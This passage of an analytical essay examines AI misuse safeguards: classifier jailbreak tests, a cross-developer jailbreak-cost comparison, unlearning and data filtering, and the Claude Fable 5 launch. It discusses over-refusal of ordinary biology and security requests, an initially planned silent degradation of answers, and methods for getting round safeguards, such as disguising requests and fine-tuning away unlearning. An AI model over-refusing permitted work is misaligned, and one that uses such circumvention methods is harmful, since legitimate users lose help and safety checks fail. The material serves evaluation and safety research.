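The researchers then trained an improved version with many more examples of permitted content. They tried different combinations of thresholds and kept the one that blocked the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on false alarms. This version covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, with a larger increase for questions about chemistry. It also required 23.7% more computation.

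Sharma and colleagues also applied the improved method to the prototype's subjects. The new version refused about 1.74% of traffic, compared with the prototype's 44%, and let through fewer of the attacks from the contest. Both errors fell, so the researchers had improved the tradeoff between them. They caution that the new version may look stronger than it is because nobody had designed those attacks to beat it.

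The same attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training, 14% on one with ordinary refusal training and 0.5% on one with the prototype's two classifiers. Refusal training did little against these attacks, but they are poor evidence about how often it stops someone who simply types a dangerous question. The attacks came from people trying hard to get past much stronger defences, often by making their questions sound innocent.

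Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* acknowledges that a bug bounty did produce one universal jailbreak. In January 2026, a team that again included Sharma and colleagues published a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, with three main changes:

- A classifier now reads the answer together with the request, so it can catch answers that look harmless by themselves.
- A cheap first check covers every conversation, and only the suspicious ones, about 5.5%, go to a more expensive classifier.
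- The cheap check is a linear probe, which adds up, with different weights, numbers that the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer.

The researchers built up to this in steps and tested each system with people:

| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
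| Request and answer read together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. It took 30 hours to find. No single attack got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives.

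The final system uses far less compute than the older classifiers and refuses fewer requests. It is probably also harder to break, though the evidence is thin. At the old rate, testers would have found between three and four serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts. They found one, which could be luck. The improvement in refusals is also smaller than it looks, because Anthropic compares 0.05% with the 2025 version's 0.38 percentage points, but the older classifiers in this comparison refused only 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two-stage one, so it may have gained some of its extra resistance by refusing more requests.

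Ball and colleagues proved that a filter much faster than the model, and without access to its weights, can't catch every attack on every possible model. The probe is extremely fast, but it uses what the guarded model has already computed about a request instead of interpreting the request from scratch. Two separate classifiers also tended to miss the same attacks, whereas the probe's mistakes were more independent of a classifier's, so combining the probe with a classifier helped more.

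Disguising a request to get past a classifier can also make the model's answers less accurate. The researchers took two attacks that had worked on the older classifiers and disguised a set of hard science questions in the same ways. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. A person who gets past a filter this way may receive wrong instructions, and a beginner might not notice. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

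Experts outside the paid programme still found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, although they needed a lot of effort and automated tools. But a false-alarm rate of one in 2,000 conversations is far less restrictive than refusing all emails, so the trade-off, at least for this subject, is much less severe than Narayanan and Kapoor's example suggests.

### Four developers compared

Each developer mostly tests its own safeguards in its own way. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge how effective such safeguards are or to compare them.

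In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI attempted to compare four leading models by running several hundred thousand prompts against them under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the tests. FAR.AI counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, and estimated how much an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find a universal attack.

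| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58, or $24 for cybersecurity alone |

The more expensive models cost at least 240 times as much to break as Grok. FAR.AI calls its results optimistic because they assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also left some known attacks out of the test. The dollar amounts measure how hard it is to find an attack with FAR.AI's own tools, not the price of buying one.

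FAR.AI reports no over-refusal rates, so a model that refused every question about biology would do very well on that part of the leaderboard. Google and xAI are unlikely to have accepted weaker safeguards in order to turn away fewer scientists, since Anthropic's 2026 classifiers refuse only one conversation in 2,000 and add little to the cost. FAR.AI also says that every weakness it found has a known defence that other developers already use. If so, much of the difference between companies comes from how much work each has done, and a company at the bottom could reduce misuse considerably before it had to choose between preventing more misuse and serving legitimate users.

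The comparison also shows why one company's safeguards may prevent less harm than its good results suggest. Someone whom Claude refuses can try Grok. If both models can do the harmful task, the stronger safeguard mainly delays the attacker.

### The users and the harm that tests leave out

One error rate is a share of harmful requests and the other is a share of harmless ones, so neither depends on how common each type is. To work out how many harmless requests a safeguard refuses for each harmful one it stops, a developer also needs to know the real mix of requests, which test sets can't provide. Anthropic's figure of 0.05% comes from real traffic, but it includes correct refusals as well as false alarms. If one request in 10,000 was truly dangerous and the system caught them all, four out of five refusals were false alarms. If one in 2,000 was, there may have been no false alarms.

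An average refusal rate over all users can also hide a much higher rate among a few of them. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand is about the kind of biology that a classifier is meant to detect. A system that refuses 0.05% of all conversations could then be refusing half of those, while other users notice nothing. Sharma and colleagues found more false alarms in chemistry, and the students in the hacking contest met far more refusals in some tasks than in others. To learn how much a safeguard hinders scientists, a developer has to measure its effects on them separately.

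The attackers in these tests are also unusual. Anthropic paid its testers for detailed answers to fixed questions, which gave them a reason to extract information the model was supposed to withhold. A real criminal only has to reach his goal, and may be able to do so without asking for anything forbidden.

These tests leave out the misuse that Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about, since each would record the request for their phishing email as harmless and the answer as helpful. A model could have over-refusal and under-refusal rates of zero on every test described here and still write phishing emails. The tests can measure how well a model follows a policy, but to find the harm that the policy permits, researchers would have to look at what people do with the answers.

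## Experiments on leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

Unlike refusals and classifiers, capability removal (leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model or deleting it) doesn't depend on separating harmful requests from harmless ones. A model that lacks the knowledge of how to make a virus more contagious can't give it to a terrorist, whatever he says about his purpose. The argument from missing context applies only if the model has an answer to give, so removal is the most direct technical challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim.

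Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never reads it, or they can train the model on everything and then try to delete part of what it learned, which researchers call unlearning. Filtering requires training a model from scratch, so only unlearning can be applied to a finished one.

To test the result, researchers ask the model about the removed subject and about neighbouring ones, such as ordinary biology. For the removed subject they mostly use WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions from 2024. The questions are close to dangerous knowledge but harmless, for example which modified viruses can carry genes into cells that aren't dividing. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Many researchers also fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of texts) to find out how quickly the knowledge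 comes back.

### Unlearning and how it comes undone

The creators of WMDP published it together with an unlearning method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). As a model reads a text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, which the next layer works from. RMU adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{dangerous}}\,\|\phi(t)-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\,\|\phi(t)-\phi_0(t)\|^2$$

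Here φ(*t*) is the list of numbers at one chosen layer for token *t*, and φ<sub>0</sub>(*t*) is the same list before unlearning. The first term pushes the numbers for dangerous text towards a fixed random direction *u* so that later layers can't use them, and *c* sets how far they are pushed. The second term keeps the numbers for ordinary text where they were, and α sets the weight of this term.

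Further training can undo most of RMU's effect, even when the training data leaves out the dangerous subject. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters. Its score on the biology part of WMDP fell from 83.2% to 44.1%, while its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, stayed at 82.4%. They then fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions that excluded the life sciences, and the WMDP score rose to 78.3%. Since this data didn't teach biology, the model must have kept most of the knowledge after RMU.

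They tried eight other unlearning methods on the same model. Two made it unusable, and the models produced by the other six scored between 76% and 83% after the same fine-tuning. Doshi and Stickland had already found in 2024 that training on unrelated data could reverse unlearning.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. Their filter has two steps:

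1. A program searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model drew up from 24,453 documents on biothreats. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in, and about 92% of documents pass this way.
2. A small classifier reads the rest and decides whether each one is about the dangerous topics or just ordinary biology.

The strong version of the filter skips the second step and removes every document the blocklist catches, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training. The weak version uses the classifier in the final phase, where it restores roughly half of the blocked documents. Filtering increased training computation by less than 1%.

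WMDP scores are easy to inflate, since a program that always picks the longest answer gets 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version, which required them to judge each answer separately. On the multiple-choice version they did worse than the unfiltered model, but not as badly as models treated with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of dangerous text. The researchers found no loss of general ability. But they had stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original biology questions, so it had much less ability to lose than Qwen3.5.

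The researchers fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about biothreats, and report that the models were more than ten times as resistant as the best earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but gave the filtered models no knowledge of biothreats.

This is still not much protection in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who could run it could run it for longer. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing time, because WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on their datasets and questions. That may overstate the difficulty, since an attacker needs research papers rather than exam questions, and many papers are free.

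Filtering failed when the information was in the prompt. The researchers had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question together with its abstract. The filtered models did well because they could still find the answers in the abstracts. Circuit breaking stopped them from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

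O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper for the model can also read it himself. But a beginner may not understand the paper, and a model that explained it would help him. Their test doesn't show how much a filtered model could explain, because they chose questions that a non-expert could easily answer given the abstract.

### Better filters

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's pretraining data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, they report that the model's WMDP score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on any harmless test. They call this a 33% reduction, because filtering removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which the score had exceeded chance. However, a model that scores 33.7% without filtering has very little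 knowledge of the subject, so the result may not carry over to one that has a lot. The researchers left fine-tuning attacks for future work.

Chen and colleagues could make their filter stricter by lowering a threshold, as developers can with a classifier that reads requests. When they made it too strict, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology. Like a classifier, a filter can miss hazardous material or flag harmless material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous biology documents, but that only 44% of what it flags is hazardous.

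Dangerous sentences often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so a filter that works on whole documents must either keep the dangerous sentences or discard the harmless text with them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens instead, with medical knowledge as the target. After token filtering, the largest models were about as good at predicting medical text as ordinary models trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. After document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering slightly reduced the models' ability in biology and had no effect on more distant subjects. Both kinds of filtering worked better with more training computation, which is encouraging because larger models might have been better at working out the missing facts from what remained.

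### Modules that a developer can remove

Filtering produces one model that lacks the knowledge. A developer who also wants a complete model, or several models with different gaps, has to pay to train each one. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to avoid this repeated training. Normally, every training example can adjust all of a model's weights. With gradient routing, examples from the dangerous subject adjust only a reserved group of weights, which the developer can later set to zero.

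Shilov and colleagues used a version of this to remove biology from a small model, with 254 million parameters, that they had trained on Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned it on biology until it had caught up with an ordinary model:

| How they removed biology | Tokens needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million |
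| Zeroing the reserved weights | 92 million |

The reserved weights therefore protected as well as the strictest filter without removing the neighbouring subjects, but the model learned general knowledge roughly 6% more slowly.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model a separate module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching modules on and off gave results close to those of five separately filtered models, with a fifth of the training compute. The gap between the capabilities the models kept and those they lost grew with model size, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though leading models are far larger. The fine-tuning attack they tested was also small, at about half a million tokens.

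Modules have a further advantage when developers can't label all their data. In one test, Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the data. Models trained with filtering predicted text on the forbidden subjects as well as an ordinary model does 85% of the way through its training, compared with 60% for models with modules removed. The researchers think that once a module has specialised in virology, unlabelled virology texts mostly change that module too. But even at 60%, the models can still predict such text fairly well, and it is hard to say how much that would help someone who wants to make a weapon.

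### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Jin and colleagues adapted the idea for models that have already learned the dangerous material. They worked with three open-weight models of a type called mixture-of-experts, in which each layer contains many small networks ("experts") and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Their method has three main steps:

1. In each layer, copy the eight experts that dangerous texts use most, compared with ordinary texts, and weaken the originals.
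2. Let dangerous texts change only the copies and ordinary texts change only the originals, while training the router to send each kind of text to the right place.
3. Delete the copies, then apply a light version of RMU to what is left.

Deleting the copies reduced Qwen3.5's WMDP biology score from 83.2% to 62.9%, and RMU then lowered it to 32.4%. More than half of the reduction came from RMU, a kind of unlearning that fine-tuning tends to reverse.

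The researchers report that their removal survives fine-tuning, but this depends on who does it. In their main test the developer puts the copies back, fine-tunes the complete model and deletes the copies again before release. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the copies. The closest test to his situation is one in which they fine-tuned the reduced model directly:

| WMDP biology score | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
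|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| After removal | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| After fine-tuning with the copies attached | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| After fine-tuning without them | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |

Without the copies, training on data that excluded the life sciences restored between half and two thirds of what the models had lost. An attacker who trained them on biology papers would presumably recover more. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* learned nothing about biothreats from unrelated text, so leaving knowledge out of a model seems much safer than deleting it afterwards.

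### What neighbouring subjects lose

Jin and colleagues also give the clearest figures for collateral damage. They divided MMLU into the subjects closest to the target (ten in biology and health, or four in computer science) and everything else:

| Model and target | Neighbouring subjects | All other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 86.9% → 66.9% | 81.7% → 79.0% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 88.7% → 68.2% | 84.4% → 83.2% |
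| Gemma 4, biology | 81.5% → 59.8% | 73.1% → 70.3% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 81.8% → 58.5% | 82.5% → 81.4% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 87.4% → 72.1% | 85.0% → 84.4% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 69.7% → 47.3% | 74.5% → 72.7% |

The change hardly affected the model's answers to history questions, but it made the model get about one in five of the medical questions it had previously answered correctly wrong. After correcting for guessing, Qwen3.5 lost 87% of its knowledge of the target and 32% of its knowledge of biology and health. Most of the loss in biology and health doesn't show up in an overall MMLU score, because those subjects make up only 15% of the questions.

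Fine-tuning with the copies attached reduced the losses to between 12 and 15 points in biology and health and between 10 and 17 in computer science, but it also restored some of the target knowledge in five of the six cases. Light RMU by itself caused much smaller losses. Intern-S2 lost only about 3 points in biology and health while its WMDP score fell to 33.3%, but fine-tuning then raised that score to 81.0%.

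The filtering studies found smaller losses, so the size of the loss isn't fixed. But they mostly used weaker models, and we don't know how much biology a leading model would lose to a filter strict enough to keep it ignorant of bioweapons. According to Glukhov and colleagues' theorem, the loss of usefulness depends on the overlap between what attackers and legitimate users need to know. A more precise filter can avoid deleting harmless material by mistake, but it can't reduce that overlap.

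### Facts and skills

Filtering training data works better for removing narrow facts than for preventing broad tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that their filter worked because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. They note that filtering has not reliably prevented tendencies such as writing toxic text, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere.

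Finding a flaw in software is a different kind of ability. A programmer reads the code, works out what it does with unexpected input and notices where it goes wrong. She needs this skill whether she wants to fix the flaw or exploit it. A model acquires it from ordinary code and general practice at reasoning, so developers can't prevent it by leaving out a small set of documents. Removing the skill would probably mean giving up much of the model's usefulness for programming. Roland and colleagues accept that where wanted and unwanted capabilities overlap this much, no method may be able to separate them cleanly.

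The cybersecurity results above don't contradict this, because WMDP tests what a model knows about hacking, and Jin and colleagues didn't ask their models to find or exploit a flaw. Even so, removing that knowledge lowered computer science scores by 15 to 23 points. Gemma 4's score on maths word problems also fell, from 71.4% to 53.6%, although fine-tuning later reversed most of that drop.

General skill can also make up for missing facts. The test with abstracts in the prompt suggests that an AI agent doesn't need to have memorised a paper if it can search the web and understand what it finds. As models get better at research, gaps in their training will probably matter less, unless the missing information is hard to find elsewhere.

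For phishing, removal is hopeless. The dangerous capability is being able to write a convincing email.

### Experts who need the knowledge

Removal avoids judging a user's purpose by treating everyone as if they were dangerous. Under the threshold rule, it is equivalent to refusing every request on the subject, so *B* includes the loss to every vaccine researcher who would have used the model. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* makes this objection to unlearning, that it ignores who is asking.

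The developer can keep a second, complete model for users it has checked. In 2025, *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* judged separate models robust but impractical and called removable expert modules an untested idea. Researchers have since built such modules. After fine-tuning, Qwen3.5 scored 81.7% on WMDP biology with the copied experts attached and 42.8% without them, so one training run can supply both versions. The developer must still use information from outside the model to decide who gets the complete version.

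### What is left of claims (a) and (b)

Claim (a), that nobody can make a general-purpose model misuse-proof, still holds, because a model that knows no virology can still do a wide range of work, including phishing. But these experiments are evidence against a broader conclusion that people might draw from the missing-context argument, that a developer can't prevent *any* dual-use misuse without knowing who is asking. For some narrow subjects, a developer can at least make misuse much harder.

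Claim (b), that usefulness and resistance to misuse trade off, also holds for removal. A classifier refuses some innocent users, while removal gives everyone a model that knows less about certain subjects. The loss may be slight for a few rare facts, but when Jin's team deleted biothreat knowledge from finished models, scores in biology and health fell by about 20 points. Removing a general skill like finding software flaws could take away most of what makes the model worth using.

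Leaving out dangerous knowledge matters most for open-weight models. Someone who downloads one can remove its other safeguards but can't recover knowledge the model never had. They have to find the material and either train the model on it or put it in the prompt. This is a real obstacle for a beginner and a modest one for a biologist.

He can also download a different model. The three that Jin's team started from are already public with their biology knowledge intact. Leaving knowledge out can therefore do the most good in a model that would otherwise know more than any model already available to download. The benefit lasts only until another developer releases an equally capable model that includes the missing knowledge.

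## The release of Claude Fable 5 as a test of the trade-off

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was open to everyone and came with strict safety classifiers. Claude Mythos 5 had the same weights but fewer safeguards, and only vetted partners could use it. Comparing the two therefore shows what the safeguards withhold. Anthropic's changes over the next three months also show how it weighed false alarms against missed attacks. Nearly all the figures come from Anthropic, which designed most of the tests and was selling the product.

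### One model, two sets of safeguards

In April, Anthropic released an earlier model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, but only to organisations that defend important software. It hoped to offer similar abilities to the public once its safeguards were strong enough, and in June it announced that they were.

In one hacking test, the model starts from known crashes in an unpatched version of Firefox and tries to turn them into working attacks. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 trials, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model's successor, which gives an idea of what the safeguards had to contain. At launch, Anthropic ran Fable 5 on a set of hacking tests that included this one, with the classifiers set to block requests, and Fable made no progress. Nobody tried to disguise the requests, so the result shows that the classifiers recognise open hacking, but not how well they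 resist a determined attacker.

The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of leading AI models, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable's answers. In normal use, a flagged request went to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, instead of being refused, and the user received a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

A fallback lowers *B*, the loss from wrongly blocking a legitimate user, because she still gets an answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *H* is 1,000 and *B* is 1 for an outright refusal. The developer should then block any request whose probability of harm is above about 0.001. If Opus's answer is 80% as useful as Fable's, *B* falls to 0.2 and the threshold to about 0.0002, so the developer should block more requests. But *H* falls too, because the malicious user also gets Opus's answer. If Opus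 can help him as much as Fable could, the block prevents no harm.

According to Anthropic, more than 95% of sessions at launch involved no fallback. Its January classifiers, which covered a much narrower range of dangerous material, had refused about 0.05% of traffic. The new ones may therefore have intervened up to 100 times as often, although sessions and conversations aren't quite the same unit. Such an increase would mainly reflect Anthropic's decision to block most of two scientific fields and a large part of computer security, rather than a comparable decline in the technology. The number of innocent users who get blocked depends heavily on how much material a developer chooses to block.

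The stricter safeguards were also hard to break. Outside participants, who were offered rewards, found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short testing period. Anthropic doesn't claim that Fable is impossible to misuse. It thinks universal jailbreaks probably can't be ruled out entirely, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people using them.

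The safeguards reduced privacy as well as causing refusals. Anthropic began keeping all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, even for business customers. One reason was to detect attacks spread over many requests, which a classifier that checks one request at a time cannot detect.

### Complaints in the first week

Anthropic had warned that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and Fortune (2026) quoted Anthropic employee Dianne Penn acknowledging this. Security researchers soon gave examples. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads an attack research team at IBM, complained that Fable rejected anything even loosely connected with security, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking the model to write secure code triggered the safeguards.

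The biology classifier was even broader. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when its writer asked Fable what protein was, the day after the launch, the question went to the weaker model. Fable was answering it normally by the time the article appeared.

These are anecdotes from people who had reason to test the limits, so they don't show how common such blocks were. But the 95% figure is consistent with them, since an average over all users can hide a very high rate among biologists and security researchers.

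The safeguard on AI development drew a different kind of complaint, because Anthropic had planned to make Fable's answers to such requests worse without telling the user. After two days of criticism, it switched to a visible fallback. Under the original design, a researcher whose harmless request triggered the safeguard would have received a poor answer and blamed the model, so nobody outside Anthropic could have counted the false alarms.

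A commentator in SecurityBrief praised Anthropic for selling one model as two products and so admitting that capability and safety are in tension. The two products do show that Anthropic's safeguards made the model less useful in June 2026. The later changes help to show how much of that usefulness better classifiers could restore.

### The export order

Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models. This was the order that Peter Swire compared with the encryption controls of the 1990s. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order required it to restrict access for foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, and that it suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time.

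The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had reported a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. When prompted this way, the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. It tested Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, among others, and found that they could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. This is an argument about marginal risk, the standard that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

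A government official could reasonably object that a bypass is also evidence about the safeguard. If one odd way of prompting gets Fable to find flaws, a variation might get it to do something that no weaker model can, and testing only the flaws in the report wouldn't reveal that. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no abilities unique to the Mythos class. It also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

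The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained while working with the government. The classifier blocked the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that it would also flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

The 99% figure covers one known technique, so we can't infer from it how many harmful requests the classifier catches in general. The announcement gives no figure for the additional false alarms. Anthropic accepted more over-refusal in exchange for less under-refusal, as we would expect from claim (b), but the size of either change isn't public.

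If Anthropic's own argument is right, users may have got very little protection in return. A request that the new classifier blocks goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws. Unless Opus's own safeguards block it, the user gets much the same help. The new classifier's greatest benefit may have been helping to end the suspension.

### The safety margin

Anthropic explained the false alarms with a diagram that places requests on a line from benign to harmful, with ambiguous ones, such as looking for security flaws, in the middle. The classifier is meant to block ambiguous and harmful requests, but it also blocks a band of requests that are probably benign. Anthropic calls this band the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

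A larger margin makes jailbreaks harder because a jailbreak typically makes a harmful request look less harmful. Imagine a classifier that scores each request from 0 to 1, with these invented scores:

| Request | Score | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a firewall | 0.05 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Find out why this program crashes | 0.30 | Allowed | Blocked |
| Look for security flaws in this program | 0.60 | Blocked | Blocked |
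| Write an attack on this program | 0.90 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Write the same attack, with the request disguised | 0.45 | Allowed | Blocked |

The disguise halves the score of the most harmful request, which gets it past a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.2. The lower threshold therefore forces the attacker to find a stronger disguise, and the disguises that Anthropic studied in January made a model's answers less accurate. But the lower threshold also blocks the programmer whose software keeps crashing, even though she would never use a disguise.

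The burden on her and others like her depends on how many innocent requests fall between the two thresholds. Few ordinary questions resemble a request for nerve-agent instructions, so a wide margin there would block hardly anyone. A wide margin for cybersecurity would block many more innocent requests, because programmers routinely debug code and debugging closely resembles searching for security flaws.

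A wide margin also complicates reports of jailbreaks, because people can get past the classifier without obtaining anything dangerous. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unblock only something in the margin or slightly beyond it, from narrow ones, which unblock one harmful behaviour, and universal ones, which unblock a whole class. It classifies every jailbreak of Fable reported by the end of June, including Amazon's, as minor.

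In early July, Anthropic published a more detailed list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should block:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, hiding from antivirus software, sabotaging a power grid | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't | Block until there are better controls on who has access |
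| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some false alarms |

By this list, Suiche's request for secure code was plainly benign. For the high-risk category, Anthropic writes that the difference between legitimate and harmful work is who is doing it and with what authorisation. A company with some of the strongest classifiers available is therefore making the argument from missing context, and it acts on that argument by reserving this work for customers it has vetted. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* adds the option of giving defenders specific outputs, such as a patch, without direct access to the model.

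The line between the two dual-use categories depends partly on what other models can do. Anthropic applies the same idea to jailbreaks in a draft severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before then would have been severe, but one that does so today scores zero because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

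This is sensible, but it makes refusal rates harder to compare over time. If Fable blocks fewer requests next year, its classifiers may have improved, or Anthropic may no longer see any point in blocking certain requests because rival models have caught up.

### Fewer fallbacks in biology

Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about bioweapons, but it was no longer sure that this was enough. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, and did better than software built for working with proteins, although Anthropic hadn't trained it for the task. This ability is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models concludes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

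Fable 5 therefore launched with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It had since rewritten the classifier's list of permitted and restricted content with expert advice, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests.

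If the mix of requests hasn't changed, the new classifier lets through about 17 of every 20 biology requests that Fable used to pass to a weaker model. Most of these were presumably about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, the uses that Anthropic expects to benefit most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which since the update has been Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Anthropic accepts that Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

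Anthropic says the new version of the classifier is better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, but its diagram also shows the boundary moving so that fewer requests are blocked. To separate the two effects, we would need to know how many harmful requests each version misses.

Anthropic doesn't say how many harmful requests the new classifier misses, only that it "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. The launch classifier blocked nearly all of biology, so it can have missed very little, and the new one may well miss more. If it misses only slightly more, an 85% fall in fallbacks is a large improvement in the trade-off curve. If it misses many more, Anthropic has mostly moved along the same curve from an extreme starting point. Some of the improvement is surely real, since the launch classifier flagged a question about protein whose answer wouldn't significantly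 help a biologist or a terrorist.

Anthropic's announcements use the 85% figure in two ways. In August, it was the fall in all biology-related fallbacks. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1* gave it as the fall in how often the safeguards fire on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two would be nearly equal if almost every fallback came from such requests, but the second figure leaves out scientists, who had the most to lose.

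### Finding flaws with Fable 5.1

Fable 5.1 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, came out on September 1. Anthropic advertised 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, but later in the same announcement it described the figure as about 60% fewer interventions per session for people using Claude Code, its programming tool. These are different measurements, because an intervention can be correct.

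Some of the reduction came from a change of policy. Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but not in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute it. It still doesn't let the model write exploits or break into networks to test their security. When Anthropic permits something it used to block, the number of interventions falls even if the classifier is no better at telling attackers from defenders.

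The new line depends on whether the user has the program's source code, a clue to their purpose that is harder to fake than a claim of permission. A company fixing its own program has the source code, whereas someone attacking that program often has only the compiled version. The clue is imperfect, because anyone can download the source code of open-source software, and some legitimate researchers study compiled programs.

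Anthropic's test results also support allowing flaw-finding while blocking exploits. In one internal test, models look for flaws in open-source software and try to turn them into attacks. It covers about 830 starting points in 228 projects. Opus 5 is available to everyone:

| Model | Trials in which it found a flaw | Attacks with the top score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 |
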